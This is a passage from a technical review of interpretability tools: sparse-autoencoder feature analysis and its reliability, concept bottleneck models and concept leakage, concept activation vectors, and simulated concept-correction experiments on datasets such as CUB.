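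Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five PhD students who work on interpretability and already knew about SAEs. After a tutorial and some practice, each student explored the news classifier for 30 minutes, then gave feedback in an interview. The students found the rankings helpful, but several of their complaints were about diagnosing errors. The snippets were too short to tell whether the classifier or the article's label was wrong. When users copied a snippet into the test box, the feature's activation could change because the surrounding text was missing. Most students wanted to see every feature active in a given article, which is where someone investigating a particular error would start. One said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The evaluation was about usability, so it collected opinions and suggestions rather than counting the faults the students found.

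*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of words instead. Its tool compares each word with the written descriptions of about 65,000 features per layer in the language model Gemma 2 2B, and retrieves the features whose descriptions are similar in meaning. It then draws these features as a map and as a network that links overlapping groups, because flattening thousands of dimensions into a map can separate close neighbours. A search for "fox" consistently brought up features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. The mix-up is informative, but it also shows how much the search depends on the descriptions, a dependence that Yan and colleagues call a key limitation. They report no user study. Starting from a word list also loses part of the benefit of using an SAE, because the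 user again has to think of the concept first.

Researchers have also used SAEs for more demanding tasks, such as searching for an objective hidden in a language model and analysing robot failures.

### SAE features as a bottleneck

In the uses covered so far, the SAE's features describe activations that the model would compute anyway. The discover-then-name CBM, a 2024 design, makes the answer depend on the features. It uses an SAE trained on CLIP's picture activations. Each feature's decoder direction is a vector in the latent space that CLIP uses for both pictures and phrases, so the method can name the feature after the closest word in a large vocabulary. A linear label predictor then learns to compute the answer from the feature values.

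This reverses the order of a label-free CBM, in which GPT-3 first lists the concepts and the network then learns to detect them. If CLIP represents watermarks and the SAE has isolated them, "watermark" can appear among the concepts without anyone suggesting it. The user can then see how much "watermark" adds to the score for "gull" and set its weight to zero.

The naming step always returns a word, however, even when none fits, so a feature for a pattern of ripples might be named "silk". Corrections are also more limited than in a standard CBM. On CUB, a person can replace the score for a hooked bill with the recorded value, but SAE features have no recorded values. The user can safely switch off a feature that responds to something absent from the picture. If the SAE misses a clearly visible watermark, though, the user can't tell whether the feature should be 1.3 or 3.7.

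### Trained features against random ones

Even a feature with a convincing description may reveal little about the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic scoring rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network preserves some of the patterns in the text. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several SAE researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to how the descriptions were produced.

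Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version they froze the decoder directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B with a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token.

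| SAE | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures how well the activations are reconstructed, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations. The next column shows how well the single best feature predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. For the last column, Korznikov and colleagues tried to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

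Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random versions match the trained SAE is too strong. They compare the trained SAE with whichever random version does best on each test, and no single random version matches it on every test. In their significance tests across several models and layers, the trained SAE was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for predicting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

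The version that does best at editing is not very random either. A direction within 37 degrees of its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with something the SAE has learned, whereas a typical random direction in this 2,304-dimensional space would reach only about 0.02. (Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.) But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to cap this similarity at about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the prediction score to 0.637. An SAE can therefore achieve most of a normal score with directions that have barely moved from random ones, so their criticism of the tests is better supported than the claim of a match.

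Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, built from known features so they could count how many each SAE found. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered far more, but on a real language model its advantage over the random versions was again small. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of how SAEs are currently evaluated, not a verdict against SAEs.

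An audit of the standard test suite, SAEBench, supports that reading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using two of the suite's measures and that the others are noisier than the field assumes. One of the two, Spurious Correlation Removal, checks whether deleting a few features can stop a classifier from using a spurious cue. It is the measure closest to the repairs that concept methods are meant to make.

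### Features across training runs

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features in each pair of SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

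In Pythia 160M, a small language model, separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear descriptions that scored well, so they were not all noise. A user who searches one SAE for a watermark feature and finds none therefore can't conclude that the model ignores watermarks.

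Gerasimov and colleagues report more favourable results from 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser criterion, in which only the decoder directions had to match and several features could share a partner. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Around half reappeared almost every time and 10% almost never. Removing unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words.

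Different runs may also describe the same thing in different terms, just as different pairs of non-parallel arrows can each be used to describe every point on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs cover much the same region of the latent space, though each SAE divides it up differently. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic descriptions could still score well. Stability therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one in cases where description scores may not.

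This is only partly reassuring for diagnosis, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured how unstable features affect predictions on ordinary text. A feature with almost no effect on average could still determine the model's answer in a small group of errors, which are the cases a user is looking for.

Using ReLU and a penalty makes SAEs more stable but less accurate at reconstruction. Only 0.3% of the features in the GPT-2 layer were unstable with this method, but the explained variance was 0.833 instead of 0.892 at a similar number of active features. Training on more data also makes features more stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one designed for 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was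 already close to its final quality at 5 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show whether the features would reappear in another SAE.

Someone who wants to repair a model also needs to know whether deleting a feature would have the same effect with another SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image networks by deleting a feature, separately deleting its closest match from another run, and comparing the changes in the network's output. A deletion counted as carrying over if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. This happened for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE, but never with an SAE whose directions stayed random. Matched features thus have more in common than chance would produce, but a repair that works with one SAE may not work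 with another.

Features can also be unreliable within a single SAE. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked which features stayed active. Common features almost always did. Among features active for between 0.5% and 5% of the inputs, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% when the number of features allowed per input rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Many of these features rank barely high enough to be kept, like red and blue in the tie above, so a small shift can push them out. Huang and colleagues raised the share by about nine percentage points by adding a training objective that keeps these features ranked above their nearest competitors. Some rare features respond to wording, however, and ought to change when a text is reworded.

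### How often the descriptions are right

Kim, Lee and colleagues built DECODE to help experts check automatically generated descriptions of a model's features. They tried it on 16,384 features from the language model Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had each written a description of every feature, and three experts examined the descriptions alongside the texts that activated the features. The experts judged whether a description was faithful and, if it was not, whether it had missed a pattern or the feature had none.

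By this method, between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained, depending on the expert. Another 43% to 46% responded to texts with no coherent pattern. However, each expert made a final judgement on only about 100 features, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest.

To check the results, one of the researchers labelled 233 features with the help of a language model. The experts' judgements agreed fairly well with these labels, scoring 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every category counts equally. The classifier's extensions of those judgements scored only 0.23 to 0.29, so the estimate that about half of the features are well explained is rough. The classifier may do better on other features, because DECODE is designed to show experts the ambiguous ones, which made these 233 harder than average.

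The experts were most useful for spotting bad features. With their classifiers, they correctly identified 67% to 87% of the incoherent features, while a rule based only on the automatic scores accepted 58% of them as well explained. All three experts blamed most of the failures in this SAE on the features themselves, which better descriptions would not have fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that a low automatic score may also reflect a poor description of a good feature.

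Some faults can't be found by reading a single description. One expert noticed a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description was accurate by itself. A similar split in a bird classifier might leave a "water background" feature that responds to every kind of water except harbours. A user who deleted it would believe the spurious cue was gone, but the classifier would still use harbours to recognise gulls.

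## What a concept score can hide: theory and measurement

The name "water" is almost right for a feature that responds to every kind of water except harbours. Concepts that people choose in advance and train on labelled pictures can mislead less visibly. For example, a CBM may score "webbed feet" correctly in every test photograph while its label predictor uses that score for something unrelated to feet.

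### Two scores that both mean "present"

Suppose a CBM has to classify birds as gulls or ducks using the single concept "webbed feet". Both birds have webbed feet, so the concept's true value is always 1 and can't separate them. But the encoder also responds to the shape of the bill, and it scores gulls 0.7 and ducks 0.9 on "webbed feet". The label predictor computes 10 × (webbed feet − 0.8), applies a sigmoid, and outputs "duck" if the result is above 0.5.

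| Bird | Score | Output | Answer | Output after a user sets the score to 1 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 0.7 | 0.27 | gull | 0.88 | duck |
| Duck | 0.9 | 0.73 | duck | 0.88 | duck |

Before the correction, the model labels every bird correctly, and the concept also looks perfectly accurate because both scores, 0.7 and 0.9, round to "present". A user who sees webbed feet and sets the score to 1 is right about the bird, but the correction removes the difference that the label predictor used to tell gulls from ducks, so it labels every gull a duck.

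This is leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of it with mutual information. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) is the average amount that knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. It is measured in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Write *C*ᵢ for the true value of a concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ for the model's representation of it, and *Y* for the label. Task leakage occurs when

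*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

so that the score reveals more about the label than the true concept does. If gulls and ducks are equally common, the score in the example carries one bit about the species and the true value carries none. Leakage between concepts occurs when

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ)

so that the score for one concept reveals more about another concept than it should. Here the "webbed feet" score also gives away whether the bill is flat.

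Both forms can lead a user to misdiagnose an error. If the model classifies a duck with an unusual bill as a gull, the user will see a low score for webbed feet and look for a problem with the feet.

### Measuring the extra information

Real scores are continuous and a representation may have many dimensions, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns the two inequalities into scores by taking the difference between the two sides of each and averaging over concepts or pairs of concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate leakage by training classifiers. Their results depended on the kind of classifier, and they tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much leaked.

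Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for several designs, with one training run each. An ordinary CBM scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for leakage between concepts. A probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution over vectors instead of one number, scored 0.108 and 0.041. An energy-based CBM scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so no extra information has to leak through them.

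### Why training encourages leakage

When a concept set is incomplete, as Knab and colleagues explain, the missing information is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it.

The grebe and the quail from the earlier example show why joint training favours the leak. They have the same true values for all three concepts, so a model without leakage can do no better than chance at telling them apart. With the usual logarithmic error, that gives a label error of ln 2, or about 0.69 per picture. Suppose the encoder scores webbed feet at 0.05 for both birds. If it raises the grebe's score to 0.30, the concept error averaged over both birds goes up by about 0.15, while the label error can fall almost to zero. Joint training minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, so this leak can lower the total for any λ below about 4.5.

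Raising λ doesn't remove the incentive to leak. A grebe score of 0.06 would add only about 0.005 to the concept error, so the leak would still lower the total loss for λ up to about 130, although the label predictor would need an enormous weight to use such a small gap. A strong penalty can therefore make a leak harder to see without removing it.

Sequential training does not reward the encoder for leaking label information, but the encoder's confidence may still vary by species, and the label predictor can learn from those differences. An independently trained label predictor is not trained on the encoder's outputs, so it cannot learn from these differences. This is why researchers treat independently trained CBMs as the low-leakage standard.

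Rounding every score to 0 or 1 does not fully solve the problem either. The encoder can still leak information about the class by marking every grebe, and no quail, as having webbed feet. A person can at least notice this leak, because the concept value is wrong.

### The right answer with the wrong concepts

A score can also mean something different from its name without carrying any extra information. Suppose a model has to decide whether a bird's wings and back match, and each can be dark or light. The encoder reports dark parts as light and light parts as dark. Two dark parts come out as two light ones, which still match. The model therefore answers correctly for every bird even though every concept score is wrong.

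Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when concepts satisfy the training objective but have the wrong meaning. If a user corrects only the wings of an all-dark bird, the model compares dark wings with a back it still scores as light and gives a wrong answer. Leakage scores can't detect the problem, because reversing a concept leaves its mutual information with everything else unchanged. Checking the concept scores against true labels reveals it immediately.

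That check requires concept labels, but shortcuts are most likely when there are no labels. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that CBMs trained without concept labels can learn completely misaligned concepts.

### The right concept from the wrong place

A score may also agree with the labels but be based on the wrong part of the image. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which some CBMs predicted concepts from regions far from the object of interest, a problem researchers call a failure of locality.

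Koh and colleagues introduced species-wide labels for CUB, so a duck with its feet under water still carries the label "webbed feet". The encoder can only match that label by using something else, such as the bill or the water. The test set has labels of the same kind, so such predictions are scored as correct.

To test whether a webbed-feet score depends on the feet, a user can cover the feet in a picture, then cover everything except the feet. The score should change mainly when the feet are covered. The test is imperfect because a partly covered picture is unlike anything in the training data, which may itself affect the score. Without some test of this kind, a user who sees a webbed-feet score of 0.9 may conclude that the model detected the feet and look elsewhere for the cause of an error.

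### Entangled concept vectors

CAVs are open to similar confusion even though nobody trains the network on concepts. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which they control which colours, shapes and textures appear together. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangular always went together.

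They then fitted CAVs and compared them by cosine similarity. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as vectors from repeated fits of the same concept. The "red" vector also tended to point away from "blue" and "green", so part of its meaning was "not blue and not green".

The small association was enough to give "red" a high TCAV score in the second network for the class "striped triangles", even though that class depends only on texture and shape. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because perfect accuracy shows only that the network didn't need red. Red could still have raised the class's logit without changing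 any answers.

They recommend computing the similarity between every pair of CAVs and checking whether it fits what the concepts mean. For example, the vectors for opposite concepts should point in different directions. In the skin-cancer model described earlier, the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels failed this check when experts had marked the comparison pictures as lacking the feature. "Regular" was more similar to "irregular" (0.11) than to any other concept, probably because both had been fitted against the same comparison pictures. The pattern disappeared with random comparison pictures, but those vectors came from the less accurate classifiers. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could support a meaningful TCAV score.

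### Layer and position

The earlier "striped" example, where tests on different layers disagreed, has a mathematical explanation. Let *f* be the part of the network between two layers. Two CAVs, *v*₁ and *v*₂, have the same effect if adding *v*₁ before *f* always equals adding *v*₂ after it:

*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires *f* to be the sum of a linear function and a periodic function with period *v*₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have that form, so CAVs from different layers generally test different versions of a concept.

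Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers disagree by checking whether the TCAV score in each layer was above or below the average score for random vectors. Their consistency score is 1 when all layers agree, 0.5 when six of eight agree, and 0 when they split evenly. The mean was 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in an ImageNet network, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower. They recommend fitting the vector at several layers to detect these disagreements.

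A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. In many image networks, a layer's activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues arrange the CAV on the same grid and calculate its length in each cell. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the vector is long on the left and close to zero on the right. It then represents "stripes on the left", even if it is labelled "stripes". This can be useful. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, left-sided vectors received high scores, while right-sided ones often did no better than random.

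In the skin-cancer model, the vector for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image, so Nicolson and colleagues flipped the example pictures at random and refitted it. The refitted vector was more accurate but still lopsided. For rulers, results from one layer suggested a positive influence on the diagnosis of cancer, while those from a later layer suggested a negative one. The classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a user could not tell from these checks whether the model relied on rulers.

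### Concepts from foundation models

Label-free CBMs replace human concept labels with the outputs of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as CLIP. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares such outputs with human labels. On CUB, the object detector Grounding DINO had an average precision of 97% and recall of 90%, while CLIP had 53% and 58%. On simple computer-generated shapes, CLIP's figures fell to 32% and 30%, perhaps because its training data contained few such images.

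*Concepts Worth Having* directly compares label quality with concept quality. The table uses CUB and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the models predict gender from 39 concepts such as "bald". The label score is F1, which combines precision and recall. The concept score is the chance that the model ranks a picture with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The VLG-CBM design takes its concept labels from Grounding DINO.

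| Model | CUB: label | CUB: concepts | CelebA: label | CelebA: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with all human concept labels | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Hybrid with 340 human-labelled pictures | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The label-free CBM identified bird species almost as well as the CBM with human labels, using concept scores that were worse than guessing. Users therefore can't tell from its answers that its explanations are wrong. A user who assumed its "hooked bill" scores described the bird's bill would misdiagnose the model.

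The comparison somewhat disadvantages label-free models. Debole and colleagues made every model use CUB's attributes so that they had true values to check against, but label-free models normally use a longer list written by a language model. A longer list would raise label accuracy, but there is no reason to think it would make the individual scores more accurate. In their earlier paper, Debole and colleagues suggest that a long list may just convey more information about the label, regardless of what the concepts mean.

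A low leakage score can also be falsely reassuring, as the label-free CBM shows. The 2025 paper measures leakage by training one simple classifier on the concepts' true values and another on the model's scores, adding concepts one at a time from least to most related to the label. The leakage score is the average advantage of the classifier trained on the model's scores, scaled so that the maximum is 1. On CelebA, VLG-CBM scored 0.92 and the ordinary CBM 0.41. On CUB, the label-free CBM scored only 0.01. But CUB's true attributes already determine the species, so the model's scores have little room to add information, and leakage could be this low even if the model's concepts meant almost nothing.

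A small number of human labels helps a lot. Debole and colleagues' hybrid, shown in the table, uses a statistical model to spread the labels from 340 pictures to others nearby in CLIP's latent space. On a set of skin lesions, it raised the concept score to 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the label-free CBM and 0.50 for VLG-CBM. Its scores were also better calibrated. When scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the pictures with a score of 0.8 have the concept. The hybrid's calibration error on CUB was 0.02, compared with 0.21 for the label-free CBM and 0.32 for the CBM with all human labels. Calibration matters to a user who has time to check only a few concepts, because checking the most uncertain scores first is only useful if those scores are more likely to be wrong.

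### The dispute over leakage

Most researchers who write about leakage want to remove it, for three reasons. Correcting a concept may erase leaked information that the label predictor needs, as in the gull example. A concept-based explanation is incomplete if the answer also depends on something the concepts don't name. Leaked information may also include spurious cues, which stop predicting the label when the data change.

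Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this view would make CBMs useless for most real tasks, where the concept set is incomplete. A model with no leakage can't be more accurate than its concepts allow. To show how much accuracy this loses, he trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts, from 7 of the 28 attribute groups. An independently trained CBM reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid CBM, which passes 500 unnamed activations to the label predictor alongside the 22 concepts, reached 73.3%.

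He calls leakage benign when the representation splits into a concept part, which a correction changes, and a residual *R*, which it leaves alone. Two conditions have to hold. One is sufficiency:

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

This means the residual contains all the information about the label that is in the input *X* but not in the true concepts *C*. The other condition is localisation, which means everything a concept contributes to the label is in the part that a correction changes. The gull model fails this condition because a single number holds both the concept and the leak.

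A split alone doesn't make the label predictor respond to corrections. Hybrid CBMs with ordinary joint training often ignore corrections because they can already predict the label from the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a term to the training objective that measures the label error after every concept is replaced with its true value. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under standard assumptions. His explanation for localisation is only a hypothesis that networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions, and that keeping each concept in one place is simpler.

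The experiments support him on corrections. With the extra term, the hybrid CBM became more accurate as he supplied true concepts, and its concept scores were about as good as the independent CBM's (0.937 and 0.939 on the measure used in the table above). He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five with the independent CBM, about as many as two independent CBMs shared. Without the extra term, it shared only 2.0.

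These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, but they don't show that corrections help in designs where a correction overwrites the leaked information. On a set of animal pictures, using only 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained CBMs with one number per concept lost accuracy when concept corrections began, even with the extra term.

His argument about explanation is weaker. He argues that with an incomplete concept set, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. Such a model can't explain why the bird is a grebe, but for diagnosis it matters that its linear label predictor shows exactly how the concept scores produced the answer. The hybrid's answer also depends on 500 unnamed numbers. Those numbers account for its 26-point advantage in accuracy, so they must decide the answer for many pictures, and the similarity of the five largest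 weights doesn't show what the unnamed numbers contribute.

Under the sufficiency condition, a spurious cue can also be part of benign leakage. If a watermark predicts "gull" in the training data and isn't on the concept list, the residual has to contain the watermark to meet the condition. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. They are a general problem, but many people hope a concept model will help them find shortcuts.

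If the user wants a model that answers accurately and can use an expert's hints, a well-trained residual is better than a strict bottleneck with half the necessary concepts. The strict bottleneck reveals more about what the model relies on, and its poor accuracy is a sign that concepts are missing.

### Compressing the concepts

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, take the opposite approach and try to squeeze the extra information out. With *Z* for the activations from which the model computes its concepts, they train it to maximise

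*I*(*Z*; *C*) + *I*(*C*; *Y*) − β *I*(*X*; *C*)

where *C* now stands for the model's concepts. The last term penalises whatever the concepts retain about the input, while the middle term rewards what they reveal about the label. Since nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, the paper tests two approximations. The table gives the range for both. "Soft" concepts can take any value from 0 to 1, and "hard" ones are 0 or 1. AwA2 and aPY are two other collections of pictures with labelled attributes.

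| Dataset and model | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, soft, joint training | 70.8% | 72.6–72.7% |
| CUB, hard, independent training | 64.4% | 68.9–69.1% |
| AwA2, hard, independent training | 83.6% | 82.3–83.4% |
| aPY, soft, joint training | 79.7% | 85.0–86.0% |

The paper's conclusion claims "uniformly higher class accuracy", but several models did slightly worse on AwA2. On CUB an ordinary network still reached 91.9%.

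Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with an impurity score, which compares how well the model's concepts predict one another with how well the true concepts do. On CUB, the penalty cut the score from 4.7 to 2.0 for the soft, jointly trained CBM. For the hard, independently trained CBM, the score fell only from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, well within the variation between runs. The smaller drop is consistent with there being less leakage to remove.

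When the researchers removed the more predictive half of the concepts, the soft CBM's impurity rose to 16.3, and the penalty reduced it only to 13.2. The model leaked much more with half the concepts and the penalty than with the complete set and no penalty, which supports Espinosa Zarlenga's view that incompleteness is the main difficulty.

It is also unclear why the penalty works. It is meant to reduce the information that concepts retain about the input, but Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary CBMs sometimes retained less than the penalised ones. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress too much and discard useful information. That may be right, but stronger compression alone can't explain the penalised models' lower impurity.

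### From bits to users

How much harm a leak does also depends on what people do. In the gull example, changing 0.7 to 1 causes an error, but a user who thinks 0.7 already means "present" would leave it alone and do no damage. We would have to study birdwatchers to learn which they would do. The probabilistic CBM's task leakage was about twice that of the ordinary CBM, but that doesn't mean it would mislead twice as many users, or any. A doctor might notice that a score for swelling reacts to the wrong part of an x-ray, or might trust the score more because its name is familiar.

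## Experiments with simulated corrections

Most experiments on corrections leave out the birdwatcher and the doctor, and take the corrections from the label file instead.

### The standard experiment

Later experiments followed a procedure that Koh and colleagues used in 2020. They replaced one concept score with its true value for every test picture and recomputed the answers, then did the same with one more concept at a time until all the concepts had their true values. Plotting the error against the number of replaced concepts gives an intervention curve.

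For the knee x-rays, where the model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues used separate validation data to choose one order for correcting the concepts, which they applied to every patient. Replacing the model's predictions for two of the ten concepts with the true values cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Because most of the true values came from a single radiologist, they took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they said that showing it would require more careful studies with people. Some improvement is to be expected, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade.

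The benefit of corrections depended on how the model was trained. The independently trained model, whose label predictor had learned from true concept values, was slightly worse than the others before any corrections but the best once all ten concepts were set to their true values. A jointly trained model that gave the concepts very little weight got slightly worse when it received the true values. Corrections also helped less with a linear label predictor than with a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. This difference is awkward for diagnosis because the linear predictor is the one whose formula a person can read, and Koh and colleagues could not explain it.

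### Setting a raw score

The bird model needed an extra step because, in the sequential and joint versions, the label predictor receives raw concept scores (logits), which a sigmoid would turn into probabilities. A true value of 1 has no matching logit, because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity. Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of each concept's logits across the training pictures for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". If these were 3 and −4, for example, the corresponding probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.02.

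This rule can fail for rare concepts. If fewer than 5% of the training pictures show a concept, the 95th percentile probably comes from a picture without it, so the rule could give "present" a score that means "absent". The usual CUB list comes close to this limit because it keeps attributes that occur in at least 10 of the 200 species (5%).

Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was one reason corrections helped the joint model less than the independent one. To check, they trained a joint model whose label predictor received probabilities. Corrections then worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

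Koh and colleagues also corrected related attributes together, because a person who can see that a wing is black can answer every question about wing colour at once. They sorted the 112 attributes into 28 groups and corrected the groups in random order. They had to correct several groups to get a large gain.

### Labels that follow the species

The bird curves have a flaw that the knee curves do not. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph the majority values for its species, so all photographs of a species have the same concept values. To look up a bird's "true" wing colour, the simulated user needs to know its species, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Each correction therefore gives the model part of the answer. Eight yes-or-no questions that each split the remaining species in half would be enough to identify one of 200, since 2⁸ is 256.

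Some careful users would give correct answers that disagree with the same labels. Suppose most photographs of a gull species show white adults, and a birdwatcher is looking at a brown young one. "Brown" is correct for this bird, but the label file has "white", which moves the model towards the right species.

Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic because the simulated experts never err and all birds of a species share the same values. They limited the problem by replacing a value only when the body part was visible in the photograph. Skirzyński and colleagues also criticize CUB because some labels are missing and correcting a bird's attributes serves no clear practical purpose. Many later methods for reducing the effort of making corrections have still relied on CUB for their main results.

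### Choosing what to check

A user with time for three checks should not spend them on concepts that make no difference. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) sets out several rules for ranking concepts. The simplest picks the concept whose score is most uncertain, meaning closest to 0.5. Another, expected change in target prediction (ECTP), also considers how much the answer would move:

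ECTP of concept *i* = *ĉ*ᵢ × D(*ŷ*₁, *ŷ*) + (1 − *ĉ*ᵢ) × D(*ŷ*₀, *ŷ*)

Here *ĉ*ᵢ is the encoder's score for the concept, which the formula uses as the probability that the concept is present. *ŷ* is the current output, and *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₀ are the outputs after setting the concept to 1 or 0. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. D(*p*, *q*) is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible answers.

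The earlier picture of a landbird in front of a lake, which the invented model called a waterbird with an output of 0.70, gives these values:

| Concept | Encoder's score | Output if absent | Output if present | ECTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.021 |
| Water background | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.060 |
| Perching feet | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.023 |

For the water background, the sum is 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.540, or about 0.06. The uncertainty rule would pick the perching feet for the user to check, but ECTP picks the water, because the answer would change completely if the water were absent. The water is really there, though, and confirming it raises the output to 0.75, further from the right answer. A simulated user would move on to the next concept, whereas a person might ask why the water matters so much in classifying a bird.

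ECTP relies on the encoder's confidence, so if the encoder makes a wrong concept prediction with near-certainty, the formula gives very little weight to the change that would correct it. Overconfidence is a risk on CUB, where Debole and colleagues found poorly calibrated scores in an ordinary CBM.

Even with a good ranking, the user has many corrections to make. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) used ECTP to order the corrections on CUB pictures that their system had flagged as likely mistakes. Correcting the first ten of the 28 concept groups gave about 60% of the possible improvement, and corrections beyond the nineteenth added almost nothing.

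### Spreading one correction to related concepts

In the standard procedure, confirming that a bird has a white wing doesn't change the model's score for a white belly, though the two often go together. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a small neural network that updates the remaining concept scores after each correction. They trained it by simulating sequences of corrections on the training pictures and penalising the difference between its updated scores and the true values. The network can't overwrite anything the user has entered. The updated scores also determine which concept the user should check next.

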